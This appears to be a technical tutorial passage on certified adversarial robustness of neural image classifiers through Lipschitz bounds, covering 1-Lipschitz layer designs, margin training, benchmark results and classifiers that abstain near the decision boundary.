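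Estimates from sampled gradients do not give certificates. The best-known method, CLEVER, by Weng and colleagues, evaluates gradients at random points in a ball and uses extreme value theory to estimate their maximum. Zhou and colleagues note that it can substantially underestimate the Lipschitz constant. This is dangerous because dividing the margin by too small a constant gives too large a radius.

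For example, suppose a score difference on the real line is 1 up to x = 0.1, falls steeply to −1 at x = 0.101, and stays there. The label changes at x = 0.1005. A method that samples 100 gradients between −0.5 and 0.5 has a 90% chance of missing the steep part, which fills only a thousandth of the interval. If it does, every sampled gradient is zero and extrapolation cannot help, so the method reports that the label is constant within 0.5 of x = 0.

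### How hard it is to compute the exact constant

In a network with one hidden layer, each positive hidden unit adds a fixed vector to the gradient. The Lipschitz constant is the length of the longest sum of these vectors over all sets of units that can be positive together. With n units there can be 2^n such sets. Virmaux and Scaman proved in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (2018) that computing the l2 constant is NP-hard even for these networks. Froese and colleagues extended this to every l_p norm.

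Froese and colleagues also show that approximating the Lipschitz constant of a network with two hidden layers within any fixed factor is NP-hard. Deciding whether a network with one hidden layer ever has a positive output is already NP-hard. Passing that output through one more ReLU gives a network that has a positive Lipschitz constant if the original output is ever positive, and is zero everywhere otherwise. Any approximation within a fixed factor must distinguish a constant of zero from a positive one, so it would also determine whether the original output is ever positive.

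Computing the Lipschitz constant of a deep network can be hard even when the input dimension is low. *APX-Hardness of Computing Lipschitz Constants for Multi-Parametric Quadratic Programs* (2026) constructs ReLU networks with a single input and divides the input line into intervals, one for each true/false assignment of n variables. The slope on each interval is proportional to the number of given two-variable conditions that the assignment satisfies. The Lipschitz constant therefore determines the largest number of conditions that can hold at once, which is NP-hard to approximate within a factor of 22/21.

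Some related results assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time. OpenAI refuted it in October 2026 with a computer-checked proof. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* explains that the new algorithm does not run in polynomial time, so P versus NP is still open and the NP-hardness results stand. However, Froese and colleagues also used the hypothesis to argue that listing all the linear pieces is essentially the fastest possible method, and that argument no longer holds.

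These results concern the worst case. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, compute the exact local constant under l1 or l∞. They represent each ReLU as either on or off and maximize the gradient norm with an integer programming solver. This can take exponential time, but stopping early still gives a valid upper bound. They do not expect the method to scale to the largest image classifiers and recommend it for checking faster methods. Froese and colleagues show that the l1 constant can be computed in polynomial time for networks in which all weights after the first layer are non-negative, as in the two-input example.

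An upper bound on the Lipschitz constant is enough for a certificate, so another option is to build the network from layers with known Lipschitz bounds. Randomized smoothing also produces scores with a known Lipschitz constant, after a change of scale, regardless of the original network's constant.

### When the radius equals the distance to the boundary

With two labels, we can write the classifier as the sign of a score difference F with Lipschitz constant L. Let z be the boundary point nearest to x. Since F(z) = 0, |F(x)| is at most L‖x − z‖, so the certificate |F(x)|/L is at most the true radius ‖x − z‖. The two are equal exactly when |F| decreases at rate L along the whole segment from x to z. In the example, this holds for x = (1, 0) but not for x = (0, 2).

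With L = 1, the certificate is exact everywhere only if F is the signed distance to the boundary. The gradient of the signed distance has norm 1 almost everywhere. Brau and colleagues state a partial converse, that if F is smooth and its gradient has norm 1 on an open set containing the boundary, then F is the signed distance near the boundary. F falls by 1 per unit of length along a path that starts at a nearby input x with F(x) > 0 and follows the gradient downhill, so the path reaches the boundary after a length of F(x). The boundary cannot be closer than F(x) because F is 1-Lipschitz, so the path is straight and F(x) is the distance to the boundary.

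A score whose gradient has norm 1 almost everywhere can still give a certified radius smaller than the distance to the decision boundary. One example is the score on the real line that equals x up to x = 1, falls with slope −1 to 0.5 at x = 1.5, and rises with slope 1 from there. Its only zero is at x = 0, so at x = 1.5 the certified radius is 0.5 but the boundary is 1.5 away.

Signed distance classifiers are networks designed so that their scores have this property. They typically combine orthogonal weight matrices with activation functions that only reorder their inputs. Neither changes the norm of a gradient as it passes back through the layers, so the norm stays at 1 wherever the gradient exists. The example with two turning points shows why such a network can still underestimate distances far from the boundary.

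A 1-Lipschitz score can represent any decision boundary, because the signed distance to a boundary is 1-Lipschitz. *Pay attention to your loss* (2021) applies this to the Bayes optimal classifier. The signed distance to its boundary gives the same labels as the classifier and the largest possible certificates.

With more than two labels, the score of each label can be the distance to the set of inputs that do not have that label, as in the section on continuity. The margin then equals the true radius. Each score difference is 1-Lipschitz, because a segment between inputs with different labels is at least as long as the sum of their distances to the boundary. The certificate from score differences is therefore exact. The theorem for score vectors divides the same margin by √2, which gives a radius 29% smaller than the true one.

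### Approaching the boundary

As an input approaches the boundary, its margin and certified radius both fall to zero. Like the true radius, the certified radius changes by at most the distance the input moves. In the two-input example, the certified radius from the global constant always equals the remaining distance on the straight path from (1, 0) to the boundary. On the straight path from (0, 2) to its nearest boundary point, it is always 71% of the remaining distance.

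The certified radius can also shrink much faster than the distance to the decision boundary. On the interval [−1, 1], the scores x and x³ have the same sign and therefore give the same labels. At x = 0.1, the first score certifies a radius of 0.1. The second has a value of 0.001 and a Lipschitz constant of 3, so it certifies only about 0.0003. The classifier is equally robust in both cases, but the second certificate is smaller because x³ is nearly flat around the boundary.

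If we require a fixed radius ε, inputs in a strip around the boundary have no certificate. In the two-input example with ε = 0.2, the strip contains every input with |s| ≤ 0.4. It extends 0.2 to either side of the vertical piece of the boundary, and no method could make it narrower there. Along the two rays, away from the corners, it extends about 0.28 to either side, so inputs between 0.2 and 0.28 from the boundary are robust but uncertified.

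## Building and training networks with a known Lipschitz constant

We can avoid the difficulty of computing a trained network's Lipschitz constant by building the network from layers that are each 1-Lipschitz. If no layer moves two inputs further apart, a chain of layers doesn't either, so the network is 1-Lipschitz. By the margin theorem, its certified l2 radius is the margin divided by √2, which we can compute with a single evaluation of the network.

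A linear layer x ↦ Wx + b is 1-Lipschitz in l2 if the largest singular value of W, its spectral norm, is at most 1. Singular values are the factors by which a matrix stretches or shrinks certain perpendicular directions. A square matrix W is orthogonal if WᵀW = I. All its singular values are then 1, so it preserves every length. This also makes the product of the layer constants a tighter bound on the network's Lipschitz constant.

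In the two-input example, dividing the first layer's weights by √2 makes that layer orthogonal, and dividing the output weights by √2 gives them norm 1. If we also halve the constant term, the score becomes s/2. The certified radii stay the same because the margin and the Lipschitz bound both halve.

### Penalties, maps and constrained optimizers

Brau and colleagues group the methods by whether they impose the bound through the training loss, the formula for the weights or the optimizer. Parseval networks, by Cisse and colleagues, use the loss. They add the penalty

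(β/2)·‖WᵀW − I‖²,

where the squared norm is the sum of the squared entries and β sets the penalty's strength. The penalty is zero exactly when WᵀW = I. With a suitable step size, one gradient step on it replaces W by W(I + ½(I − WᵀW)), which changes each singular value σ to σ(3 − σ²)/2. A singular value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, 0.98 and 0.999.

During training, the gradient of the classification loss keeps pulling W away from orthogonality, so the penalty does not guarantee a Lipschitz constant of 1. If each layer of a 32-layer network had a spectral norm of 1.01, the network's constant could be as high as 1.37. A certificate that assumed a constant of 1 could then be 37% too large.

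Other methods compute W from a matrix θ of free parameters, using a formula that makes W satisfy the bound for every θ (or, for block reflectors, every θ of full rank). Ordinary gradient descent can then update θ without constraints. In the table, A = θ − θᵀ, and D is a diagonal matrix whose i-th entry is the sum of the absolute values in row i of θᵀθ.

| Method | Formula | Singular values of W |
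|---|---|---|
| Spectral normalization | W = θ/‖θ‖ | largest is 1 |
| Matrix exponential | W = exp(A) | all 1 |
| Cayley transform | W = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹ | all 1 |
| AOL (almost-orthogonal layer) | W = θD^(−1/2) | at most 1 |
| Block reflector | W = I − 2θ(θᵀθ)⁻¹θᵀ | all 1 |
| SLL (residual layer) | x − 2θD⁻¹·ReLU(θᵀx + b) | not a linear layer |

The exponential gives an orthogonal matrix because Aᵀ = −A, so exp(A)ᵀ·exp(A) = exp(−A)·exp(A) = I. In two dimensions, A contains one free number a, and exp(A) is a rotation by the angle a. The Cayley transform rotates by 2·arctan(a), up to sign, so it cannot produce a rotation by 180°. Luo and colleagues point out that, in any dimension, the Cayley transform cannot produce an orthogonal matrix that has −1 as an eigenvalue.

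For AOL, each diagonal entry of D − θᵀθ equals the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. A symmetric matrix with this property has no negative eigenvalues, so vᵀθᵀθv ≤ vᵀDv for every v. Setting v = D^(−1/2)x gives ‖Wx‖² ≤ ‖x‖².

A block reflector reverses the part of the input that lies in the span of the columns of the matrix θ and leaves the rest unchanged. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025) use it to build a classifier called BRONet in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*. The reflector's formula needs no iterative approximation. They report that SOC and LOT, two earlier constructions that do need one, can produce layers that are not exactly orthogonal.

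SLL is a residual layer, which adds a correction to its own input. In general, adding a 1-Lipschitz correction can double distances, but this formula prevents that. If the input changes by δ, let u = θᵀδ, and let v be the resulting change in the ReLU outputs. The squared length of the output change is

‖δ‖² − 4·uᵀD⁻¹v + 4·vᵀD⁻¹θᵀθD⁻¹v.

The AOL inequality bounds the last term by 4·vᵀD⁻¹v, so the total is at most ‖δ‖² − 4·Σᵢ v_i(u_i − v_i)/D_ii. Each v_i lies between 0 and u_i, so every term of the sum is non-negative and the output changes by at most ‖δ‖.

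The optimizer can also keep the weights orthogonal. Training starts with an orthogonal W, and each step multiplies it by another orthogonal matrix. If G is the gradient of the loss with respect to W and α is the step size, the update is

W ← W·exp(−α(WᵀG − GᵀW)/2).

In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) combine this method with the Adam optimizer. For small steps, they replace the exponential with the first few terms of its series, which takes less computation but gives a matrix that is not exactly orthogonal. The shortest version, I + B + B²/2, can lengthen a vector by about two parts in ten million per step at the largest update B for which they use it. To stop these errors from accumulating, they reset each W to the nearest orthogonal matrix after every pass through the training data.

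### Convolutions

Most image classifiers use convolutions, which compute each output pixel from a small window of input pixels and apply the same weights, called the kernel, at every position. A convolution's Lipschitz constant can be larger than the norm of its kernel. For example, on a single row of pixels, the kernel (0.71, 0.71) has norm of about 1 but multiplies a row of equal values by about 1.4. The kernel (0.5, 0.5) gives a 1-Lipschitz convolution, but it erases a row that alternates between +1 and −1.

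If the window wraps around at the image's edges, a Fourier transform splits the convolution into an independent part for each frequency. With c channels (numbers per pixel), each part is multiplication by a c × c complex matrix. The convolution is 1-Lipschitz exactly when all these matrices have spectral norms of at most 1, so we can constrain each matrix separately with a formula such as the Cayley transform or the block reflector. Every layer then requires complex arithmetic, a Fourier transform and its inverse. *Orthogonium* (2026) is a software library of such 1-Lipschitz layers that also supports common variants of convolution, such as those that skip pixels or process channels in groups.

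### Why standard attention is not Lipschitz

Transformers, which underlie language models and many image classifiers, represent an input as a list of vectors called tokens. An attention layer replaces each token with a weighted average of linearly transformed tokens, with weights that depend on dot products between tokens. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) proves that this layer has no finite Lipschitz constant on unbounded inputs.

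The proof is easiest to follow when each of the N tokens is a single number. The new value of token i is the sum of p_j·x_j over all tokens j, where p_j is proportional to exp(a·x_i·x_j) for some constant a. At x_i = 0 the weights p_j are all equal, and the derivative of the new value with respect to x_i is

1/N + a·(variance of the tokens).

With a = 1 and the tokens 0, 10 and −10, the derivative is 67. With 0, 100 and −100 it is 6,667, and it grows without limit as the tokens spread out.

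Attention has a Lipschitz constant on a bounded set of inputs, but the constant depends on the size of the set. *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) constructs attention layers that are 1-Lipschitz on a given bounded region. Each layer's step size must suit the region its inputs can occupy.

Kim and colleagues replace the dot product in self-attention with the negative squared distance between transformed tokens. The resulting layer is Lipschitz everywhere if both tokens go through the same linear map, but the bound on its l2 Lipschitz constant grows roughly as √N·log N for N tokens. For 196 tokens, one attention unit of width 64 and weight matrices of norm 1, their formula gives a bound of about 24 per layer. *LipsFormer* (2023) uses cosine similarity instead, and multiplies the output of the residual branch in each of its m blocks by 1/m. If every branch has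 a Lipschitz constant of at most κ before scaling, the network's constant is at most (1 + κ/m)^m, which never exceeds e^κ.

Low Lipschitz bounds have so far reduced accuracy considerably. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 145 million parameters. A model with a bound below 10 reached 21.2% accuracy on internet text, compared with 39.4% for an unconstrained model. Matching the unconstrained model required a bound of 10^264. That bound is probably very loose, because the largest internal value they observed in that model on a batch of text was 160, versus 148,480 in the unconstrained one. But computing a certificate still requires dividing by the bound, even if typical inputs stay far from the worst case.

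In *LipShiFT*, Menon, Franco and Günnemann (2025) replaced attention with an operation that shifts some channels to neighbouring positions in images. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 36/255, they report 63.2% certified accuracy, compared with 33.1% for CertViT, an earlier transformer with distance-based attention. To calculate certificates, they multiply the Lipschitz bound by one minus the dropout rate, the share of units switched off at random during training. They justify this step empirically, without a proof, and it is valid only if the network also scales its values down by the same factor when it classifies. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

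### What norm limits prevent a network from computing

A ReLU network can compute |x| as max(0, x) + max(0, −x). The weights are (1, −1) in the first layer and (1, 1) in the second, and both vectors have norm √2. Scaling each vector to norm 1 makes the network compute |x|/2, so certificates that assume a Lipschitz constant of 1 become half as large.

Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018) prove in *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation* that a common kind of layered network must be linear if its gradient has norm 1 almost everywhere. The result covers networks with a single output, weight matrices of spectral norm at most 1, and activation functions that, like ReLU, are 1-Lipschitz, never decrease and act on each unit separately. No layer in such a network can increase the gradient's norm during backpropagation, so no layer can decrease it either if the norm is to be 1 at the input. A ReLU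 passes the gradient on where its input is positive and blocks it elsewhere, so every ReLU that affects the output must have a positive input, which makes the network linear. A score equal to the signed distance to the decision boundary would give exact certificates, but such a network can compute that score only if the boundary is flat.

Anil and colleagues divide a layer's units into groups and sort the values in each group, an operation they call GroupSort. This avoids the loss of gradient length because sorting only reorders numbers. With groups of two, known as MaxMin, a network can compute |x| using only weight matrices of norm 1. It turns x into (x, −x)/√2, sorts this pair to get (|x|, −|x|)/√2, and applies the weights (1, −1)/√2 to get |x|.

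Residual layers can also restore the lost expressive power while keeping ReLU. The SLL formula with θ = 1 and b = 0 gives x − 2·max(0, x), which is −|x|. *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (2025) proves that 1-Lipschitz residual networks with ReLU can approximate every single-output 1-Lipschitz function on a bounded set. Anil and colleagues prove a similar result for GroupSort. According to Brau and colleagues, the question is still open for functions with several outputs, which a classifier with many labels needs.

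The loss is more severe under l∞. In *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2022) study networks in which the absolute weights entering each unit add up to at most 1 and a 1-Lipschitz function acts on each unit separately. If inputs have d entries, each 0 or 1, any two different inputs are l∞ distance 1 apart, so some 1-Lipschitz classifier certifies a radius of 1/2 at all of them. But for every non-constant labelling rule that depends only on the number of ones, there is a dataset on which these networks cannot certify a radius above 1/(2d).

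The logical OR, which gives label 1 if any input value is 1, shows why. Take the all-zero input and the d inputs with a single 1. If we compare the all-zero input with each of the others, the changes in a first-layer unit add up to at most 1, because its absolute weights do. The same limit holds in every later layer, since each unit there is a function of a weighted sum with total absolute weight at most 1. The changes in the difference between two scores therefore add up to at most 2, so at least one of the d changes is at most 2/d. The margins at the two inputs in that comparison add up to at most 2/d, so one of them is at most 1/d. Its certified l∞ radius, which is half the margin, is at most 1/(2d). For d = 3072 this is 0.00016, far less than one brightness step of 1/255.

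Taking the maximum of all d values computes OR without this loss, and sorting the values gives the maximum. MaxMin compares only two values at a time, so it needs more than log₂ d layers to approximate the maximum, and depth proportional to d for some other logical functions. Zhang and colleagues therefore designed SortNet, in which each unit sorts its inputs by size before applying its weights. To avoid sorting during training, they give the i-th largest value the weight (1 − ρ)ρ^(i−1). If the inputs are non-negative, the weighted sum equals the average maximum when each input is set to zero with probability ρ, so they can estimate it by random sampling. SortNet reached a certified accuracy of 93.4% on MNIST test images at an l∞ distance of 0.3 and 40.4% on CIFAR-10 images at 8/255.

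### Training for large margins

A 1-Lipschitz network gives valid certificates however we train it, but the certified radii are small unless the margins are large. Let M be the network's score for the correct label minus its highest other score. Certifying the correct label at l2 distance ε requires M to exceed √2·ε, or about 0.2 for ε = 36/255. The hinge loss max(0, √2·ε − M) penalizes margins below this threshold.

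The usual training loss for classifiers, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. We can adapt it by subtracting an offset m from the correct label's score, dividing all scores by a temperature t, and multiplying the loss by t. With two labels this gives

t·log(1 + exp((m − M)/t)).

A typical offset is √2·ε. As the temperature t approaches zero, the formula becomes the hinge loss max(0, m − M). At higher temperatures, the loss keeps decreasing as the margin grows beyond the target. If m = 0.2 and M is already 0.4, the loss falls with M at a rate of 0.02 for t = 0.05 and 0.40 for t = 0.5.

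Larger margins on easy examples can reduce clean accuracy, the accuracy on unperturbed inputs. If two inputs with different labels are a distance r apart, their certified radii add up to at most r, so moving the boundary away from one can push it past the other. A network with AOL layers, trained with an offset and temperature in the loss, labels 71.6% of CIFAR-10 images correctly and certifies 49.0% at ε = 108/255. BRONet labels 81.6% correctly but certifies only 42.5% at the same ε. The two networks differ in their layers as well as their losses, so training explains only part of the difference in results.

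Lai and colleagues argue that a 1-Lipschitz network cannot have large margins on all examples, so training should not use capacity on examples whose margins are already large. Their logit annealing loss multiplies cross-entropy, with an offset and temperature, by (1 − p)^β, where p is the probability of the correct label and β is a positive constant. The factor shrinks towards zero as p approaches 1. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small images, the median certified radius was 0.284 with this loss and 0.258 with cross-entropy. A loss that rewards larger margins without limit gave 0.275.

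### LipNeXt

LipNeXt uses neither convolutions nor attention. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution on a single channel, with wrap-around at the edges, preserves the length of every input only if its kernel has exactly one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution shifts the image and may change its sign.

We can see why by considering two images that each have one non-zero pixel, in different positions. They are perpendicular as vectors, and a linear map that preserves lengths must keep them perpendicular. But if the kernel has several non-zero entries, we can place the two pixels so that their outputs overlap in exactly one pixel, so the outputs are not perpendicular. This argument requires the image to be at least 2k − 1 pixels wide and high for a k × k kernel, a condition missing from the paper's theorem. On a row of three pixels, for example, the kernel (2/3, 2/3, −1/3)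 preserves all lengths despite having three non-zero entries.

Each LipNeXt block computes

σ(M·Rᵀ·S(R(X + p)) + b)

from an image X with many channels. It adds a learned pattern p that marks positions, then multiplies the channels at each pixel by an orthogonal matrix R. The shift S moves one sixteenth of the channels by one pixel in each of four directions and leaves the other three quarters in place. The block then applies Rᵀ, another orthogonal matrix M, a constant b and an activation function σ, which takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels. Every step is 1-Lipschitz, and repeated blocks carry information across the whole image.

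The main versions have 32 blocks and between 1,024 and 5,792 channels, which gives 64 million to 2 billion parameters. Hu and colleagues tested the design choices on CIFAR-10 with a 256-million-parameter version that had a certified accuracy of 73.2% at ε = 36/255. Removing the shifts lowered this to 53.6%, and shifting every channel lowered it to 67.4%. Changing the activation function, the treatment of the edges or the optimizer's corrections lowered the 73.2% by at most 1.1 points. The sampling error for 10,000 test images is about 0.4 points, so some of these smaller differences may be noise.

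Wider networks performed better throughout the range tested. On 400 ImageNet classes at ε = 1, certified accuracy rose from 22.9% with 1,024 channels to 30.0% with 4,096. With 2,048 channels, certified accuracy rose from 22.4% with 8 blocks to 26.2% with 32, but only to 26.8% with 128.

### Certified accuracy and the effect of generated data

LipNeXt is the newest classifier that Brau and colleagues discuss in their October 2026 tutorial. The table compares it with BRONet and, for ImageNet at ε = 1, with LiResNet, an earlier convolutional network whose training loss keeps its Lipschitz bound small. All distances are l2. "Generated images" shows whether training also used images from a diffusion model.

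| Dataset | ε | Network | Parameters | Generated images | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | BRONet | 68M | no | 81.6% | 70.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | LipNeXt | 256M | no | 85.0% | 73.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | BRONet | 68M | yes | 87.2% | 78.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | LipNeXt | 512M | yes | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 36/255 | BRONet | 68M | no | 54.3% | 40.2% |
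| CIFAR-100 | 36/255 | LipNeXt | 256M | no | 57.4% | 44.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 36/255 | BRONet | 68M | yes | 61.6% | 49.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 36/255 | LipNeXt | 512M | yes | 63.6% | 55.2% |
| ImageNet | 36/255 | BRONet | 86M | no | 49.3% | 37.6% |
| ImageNet | 36/255 | BRONet | 86M | yes | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| ImageNet | 36/255 | LipNeXt | 2B | no | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | 1 | LiResNet | 51M | no | 18.8% | 14.2% |
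| ImageNet | 1 | LipNeXt | 2B | no | 41.0% | 22.4% |

The distance 36/255, or about 0.14, is small. Spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, it changes each by less than one brightness step. Certifying larger distances lowers clean accuracy, even for the same design. Hu and colleagues trained separate 2-billion-parameter networks for the two ImageNet distances, and the network for ε = 1 had clean accuracy 16 points lower than the other.

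Training with generated images raised BRONet's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 7.7 points at ε = 36/255 and by 12.0 points at 108/255. The choice of layer mattered less. When Lai and colleagues tested seven kinds of 1-Lipschitz layer in similar networks, all trained with generated images, certified accuracy at 36/255 ranged only from 76.4% to 78.3%. For the 256-million-parameter LipNeXt, generated images added 6.0 points, and doubling the parameter count added another 2.5. Without generated images, making LipNeXt still larger improved its clean accuracy but lowered its certified accuracy, which Hu and colleagues attribute to overfitting on a small dataset.

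Generated images had a smaller effect on ImageNet, where they added 3.1 points to BRONet's certified accuracy at 36/255. LipNeXt, which uses no generated images but has about 23 times as many parameters, exceeds that result by only 0.5 points. More data brings diminishing returns. Brau and colleagues cite measurements by Prach and Lampert on CIFAR-10, in which each doubling of the training set added about 5 points of certified accuracy.

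## Classifiers that may decline to answer near the boundary

Since strict global robustness is impossible for a classifier that uses more than one label, Leino and colleagues relax it by adding an output ⊥, which means that the classifier declines to answer. They call a classifier F ε-globally robust if, for all inputs x1 and x2,

‖x1 − x2‖ ≤ ε implies F(x1) = F(x2), F(x1) = ⊥ or F(x2) = ⊥.

Here the classifier declines to answer by returning ⊥ as an explicit output, not by running forever. The output still jumps, but only between a label and ⊥, which the definition permits. A classifier that always returns ⊥ satisfies the definition, so the share of inputs that get a label matters too.

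Any two inputs with different labels must be more than ε apart, so ⊥ fills a band at least ε wide. On a straight line from an input with label a to an input with another label, let p be the point after which label a no longer occurs, and q the point after p where the next label begins. Inputs with label a lie arbitrarily close to p, and inputs with a different label lie arbitrarily close to q, so p and q are at least ε apart. Every point between them on the line gets ⊥.

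If the data are spread out, the band contains many inputs. Suppose inputs are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and the classifier gives each of two labels equally often. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality then implies that the classifier returns ⊥ on at least 2Φ(ε/(2σ)) − 1 of all inputs, which is 38% for ε = σ and 68% for ε = 2σ. But if the classes are more than ε apart, the band can lie in the gap between them, and the classifier can answer on every input from either class.

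### Computing a score for ⊥

Leino and colleagues start from an ordinary network with scores F_i and a bound L_ij on how fast the difference between the scores of labels i and j can change. For an input x and a chosen distance r, their construction has four steps:

1. Compute the scores and find the label j with the largest one.
2. For each rival i, add r·L_ij to F_i(x), which allows for the most that i can gain on j within distance r.
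3. Use the largest of these sums as the score of ⊥.
4. Return j if its score is larger than that of ⊥, and ⊥ otherwise.

The classifier therefore returns j only if F_j(x) − F_i(x) > r·L_ij for every rival i, which is the Lipschitz certificate for radius r.

Setting r = ε/2 makes the classifier ε-globally robust. Suppose x1 and x2 are within ε of each other and get the labels a and b. Their midpoint is within ε/2 of both. The certificate at x1 proves that the original network labels the midpoint a, and the certificate at x2 proves that the network labels it b, so a = b.

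In the two-input example, the score difference s has Lipschitz bound L = 2. For ε = 0.5, r·L = 0.25 · 2 = 0.5, so the classifier returns ⊥ wherever |s| ≤ 0.5. The table shows this band along several horizontal lines.

| x2 | "minus" | ⊥ | "plus" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | x1 < 0.25 | 0.25 ≤ x1 ≤ 0.75 | x1 > 0.75 |
| 0.5 or −0.5 | x1 < 0 | 0 ≤ x1 ≤ 0.75 | x1 > 0.75 |
| 1 or −1 | x1 < −0.5 | −0.5 ≤ x1 ≤ 0.5 | x1 > 0.5 |
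| 2 or −2 | x1 < −1.5 | −1.5 ≤ x1 ≤ −0.5 | x1 > −0.5 |

At x2 = 0, the band is 0.5 wide, the minimum that the definition allows. Along the two slanting rays of the boundary, its perpendicular width is 1/√2, or about 0.71, because s changes by only √2 per unit of distance there, less than the rate of 2 used in the construction. The inputs (1, 0) and (0, 2) keep the label "plus", but (0.6, 0) changes from "plus" to ⊥.

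### Keeping the band away from the data

*Playing it Safe* (2019) had already proposed abstaining within a fixed distance of a classifier's decision boundary and training the classifier and its abstention region together. It notes that minimizing the errors directly is intractable. Leino and colleagues can use ordinary training because their score for ⊥ is a simple formula.

"Globally-Robust Neural Networks" treats ⊥, the output for declining to answer, as an extra class that is never correct, and minimizes cross-entropy. The loss is small only if the correct label's score is well above the score of ⊥, which means that the prediction is both correct and certified. Training can lower the loss by increasing the margin or by reducing the Lipschitz bounds. Lipschitz-margin training, by Tsuzuku and colleagues, instead raises the scores of all wrong labels, so it also penalizes labels whose boundaries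 are far from the input.

The Lipschitz bound is the product of the layers' spectral norms. Leino and colleagues compute each norm by the power method, which approaches it iteratively from below. A rough value is enough during training, but the final certificates are valid only if the iteration has converged. They compute the final bound once, and certifying an image then takes a single evaluation of the network.

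Leino and colleagues prove that if local bounds, one for each input, can certify a finite set of inputs, then some other classifier gives those inputs the same labels and certifies them all with a single global bound. Certified inputs with different labels are more than 2ε apart, so this classifier can use a score based on distances, as in the construction for separated classes. The proof does not show that training can find such a classifier.

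These networks, called GloRo Nets, had the best deterministic results on several datasets in 2021. On CIFAR-10, at an l2 distance of 36/255, a GloRo Net labelled 77.0% of test images correctly and certified 58.4%, compared with 51.3% for the best earlier deterministic method. Randomized smoothing certified 64.2%, but took more than ten hours for the whole test set, while the GloRo Net took 0.4 seconds. The GloRo Net's global Lipschitz bound was 15.8, but the steepest change the researchers could find was 11.0, so a tighter bound might have certified more images. Newer Lipschitz networks such as LipNeXt certify considerably more.

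### How much refusing can gain

A certificate of radius ε/2 at x proves that the label is constant within ε/2 of x. But if the classifier refuses every input that has no such certificate, no input within ε of x can get a different label, so refusing doubles the protected distance. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that refusing can gain at most this factor of two, if we ignore computing time.

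Suppose a classifier can output ⊥, but it labels x correctly and gives every input within ε of x either the correct label or ⊥. We can use it to build a classifier without ⊥ that is correct on every input within ε/2 of x. Given an input x′ within ε/2 of x, the new classifier copies the old one's output if it isn't ⊥. Otherwise, it searches within ε/2 of x′ for any input that the old classifier does label, and copies that label. The search succeeds because x is one such input. Any input it finds is within ε of x, so the copied label is correct.

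In the other direction, a classifier that is robust at ε/2 becomes robust with refusals at ε if it refuses whenever a search finds a differently labelled input within ε/2. This follows from the midpoint argument. Both searches can take far too long for real networks, but a certificate can replace the second, as it does in GloRo Nets. The classifier then refuses some inputs unnecessarily.

Tramèr used the theorem to check 14 published methods for detecting adversarial examples, most of which had no proof. The claims for 12 of them implied that there are classifiers far more robust than any known, and later attacks broke many of these methods. Certified methods were consistent with the theorem. One certified detector for CIFAR-10 had a provable error within 3 percentage points of the value the theorem predicts from the best certified classifier.

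### Certified detection for trained classifiers

*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, October 2026) describes a method that adds refusals to a trained classifier without retraining it. It defines a certified detector as one that refuses every input x̂ that lies within ε of a clean input x and has a different label from x, even if the detector would also refuse x. If any input can be clean, the detector may accept only inputs that are robust at ε, so the band of refused inputs around the boundary is at least 2ε wide. Leino and colleagues require robustness only at ε/2 for the same attack distance.

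The guarantee follows from the margin q. Between x and x̂, the lead of x's label over x̂'s label falls from at least q(x) to at most −q(x̂). If the scores are L-Lipschitz, this lead can change by at most √2·L·ε, so

q(x̂) ≤ √2·L·ε − q(x).

The detector has no access to x, but q(x) is never negative, so it can catch every such x̂ by rejecting every input whose margin is at most √2·L·ε. This is the GloRo rule with r = ε.

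Zhang and colleagues tested the rule on CIFAR-10 with SortNet, whose Lipschitz constant is known. The rule refused every successful attack, along with 10.5% of clean images at ε = 0.1, 58.5% at ε = 0.5 and 95.0% at ε = 1. Their baseline, which refused images whose certified radius under SortNet was below ε, refused 86.0% of clean images at ε = 0.5. But the certified radius is q/(√2·L), so the two rules are the same inequality when they use the same constants, and the reported improvement must come from a difference in the constants or the set-up. The guarantee for a threshold of √2·ε would also need a separate proof, because SortNet limits changes in l∞, which implies only that a score difference changes by at most 2 per unit of l2 distance.

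Ordinary networks have no useful global bound, so Zhang and colleagues estimate a local one by attacking the image z that the classifier receives. The attack takes ten gradient steps, staying within distance ε of z, and produces an image z′. Let q(x) be the lead of z's label at an image x, which is negative if the classifier gives x a different label. The simpler of their two detectors replaces √2·L·ε with q(z) − q(z′) and refuses to answer if q(z) + q(z′) is no larger than this difference. The condition simplifies to q(z′) ≤ 0, so the detector refuses exactly when the attack removes the label's lead.

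This resembles Tramèr's second construction, with an attack in place of an exhaustive search. An adversarial image always has an image with a different label within ε of it, namely the original. But a failed attack does not prove that no such image exists. Zhang and colleagues therefore also report how many successful attacks the detector refuses with a local estimate large enough for the proof to apply. A user cannot check this condition without the original image, so the "certified" share describes an experiment and cannot certify a new input.

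| Network and dataset | ε | Attacks refused | "Certified" share of attacks | Clean images refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 100% | 76.4% | 29.5% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 100% | 82.6% | 92.7% |
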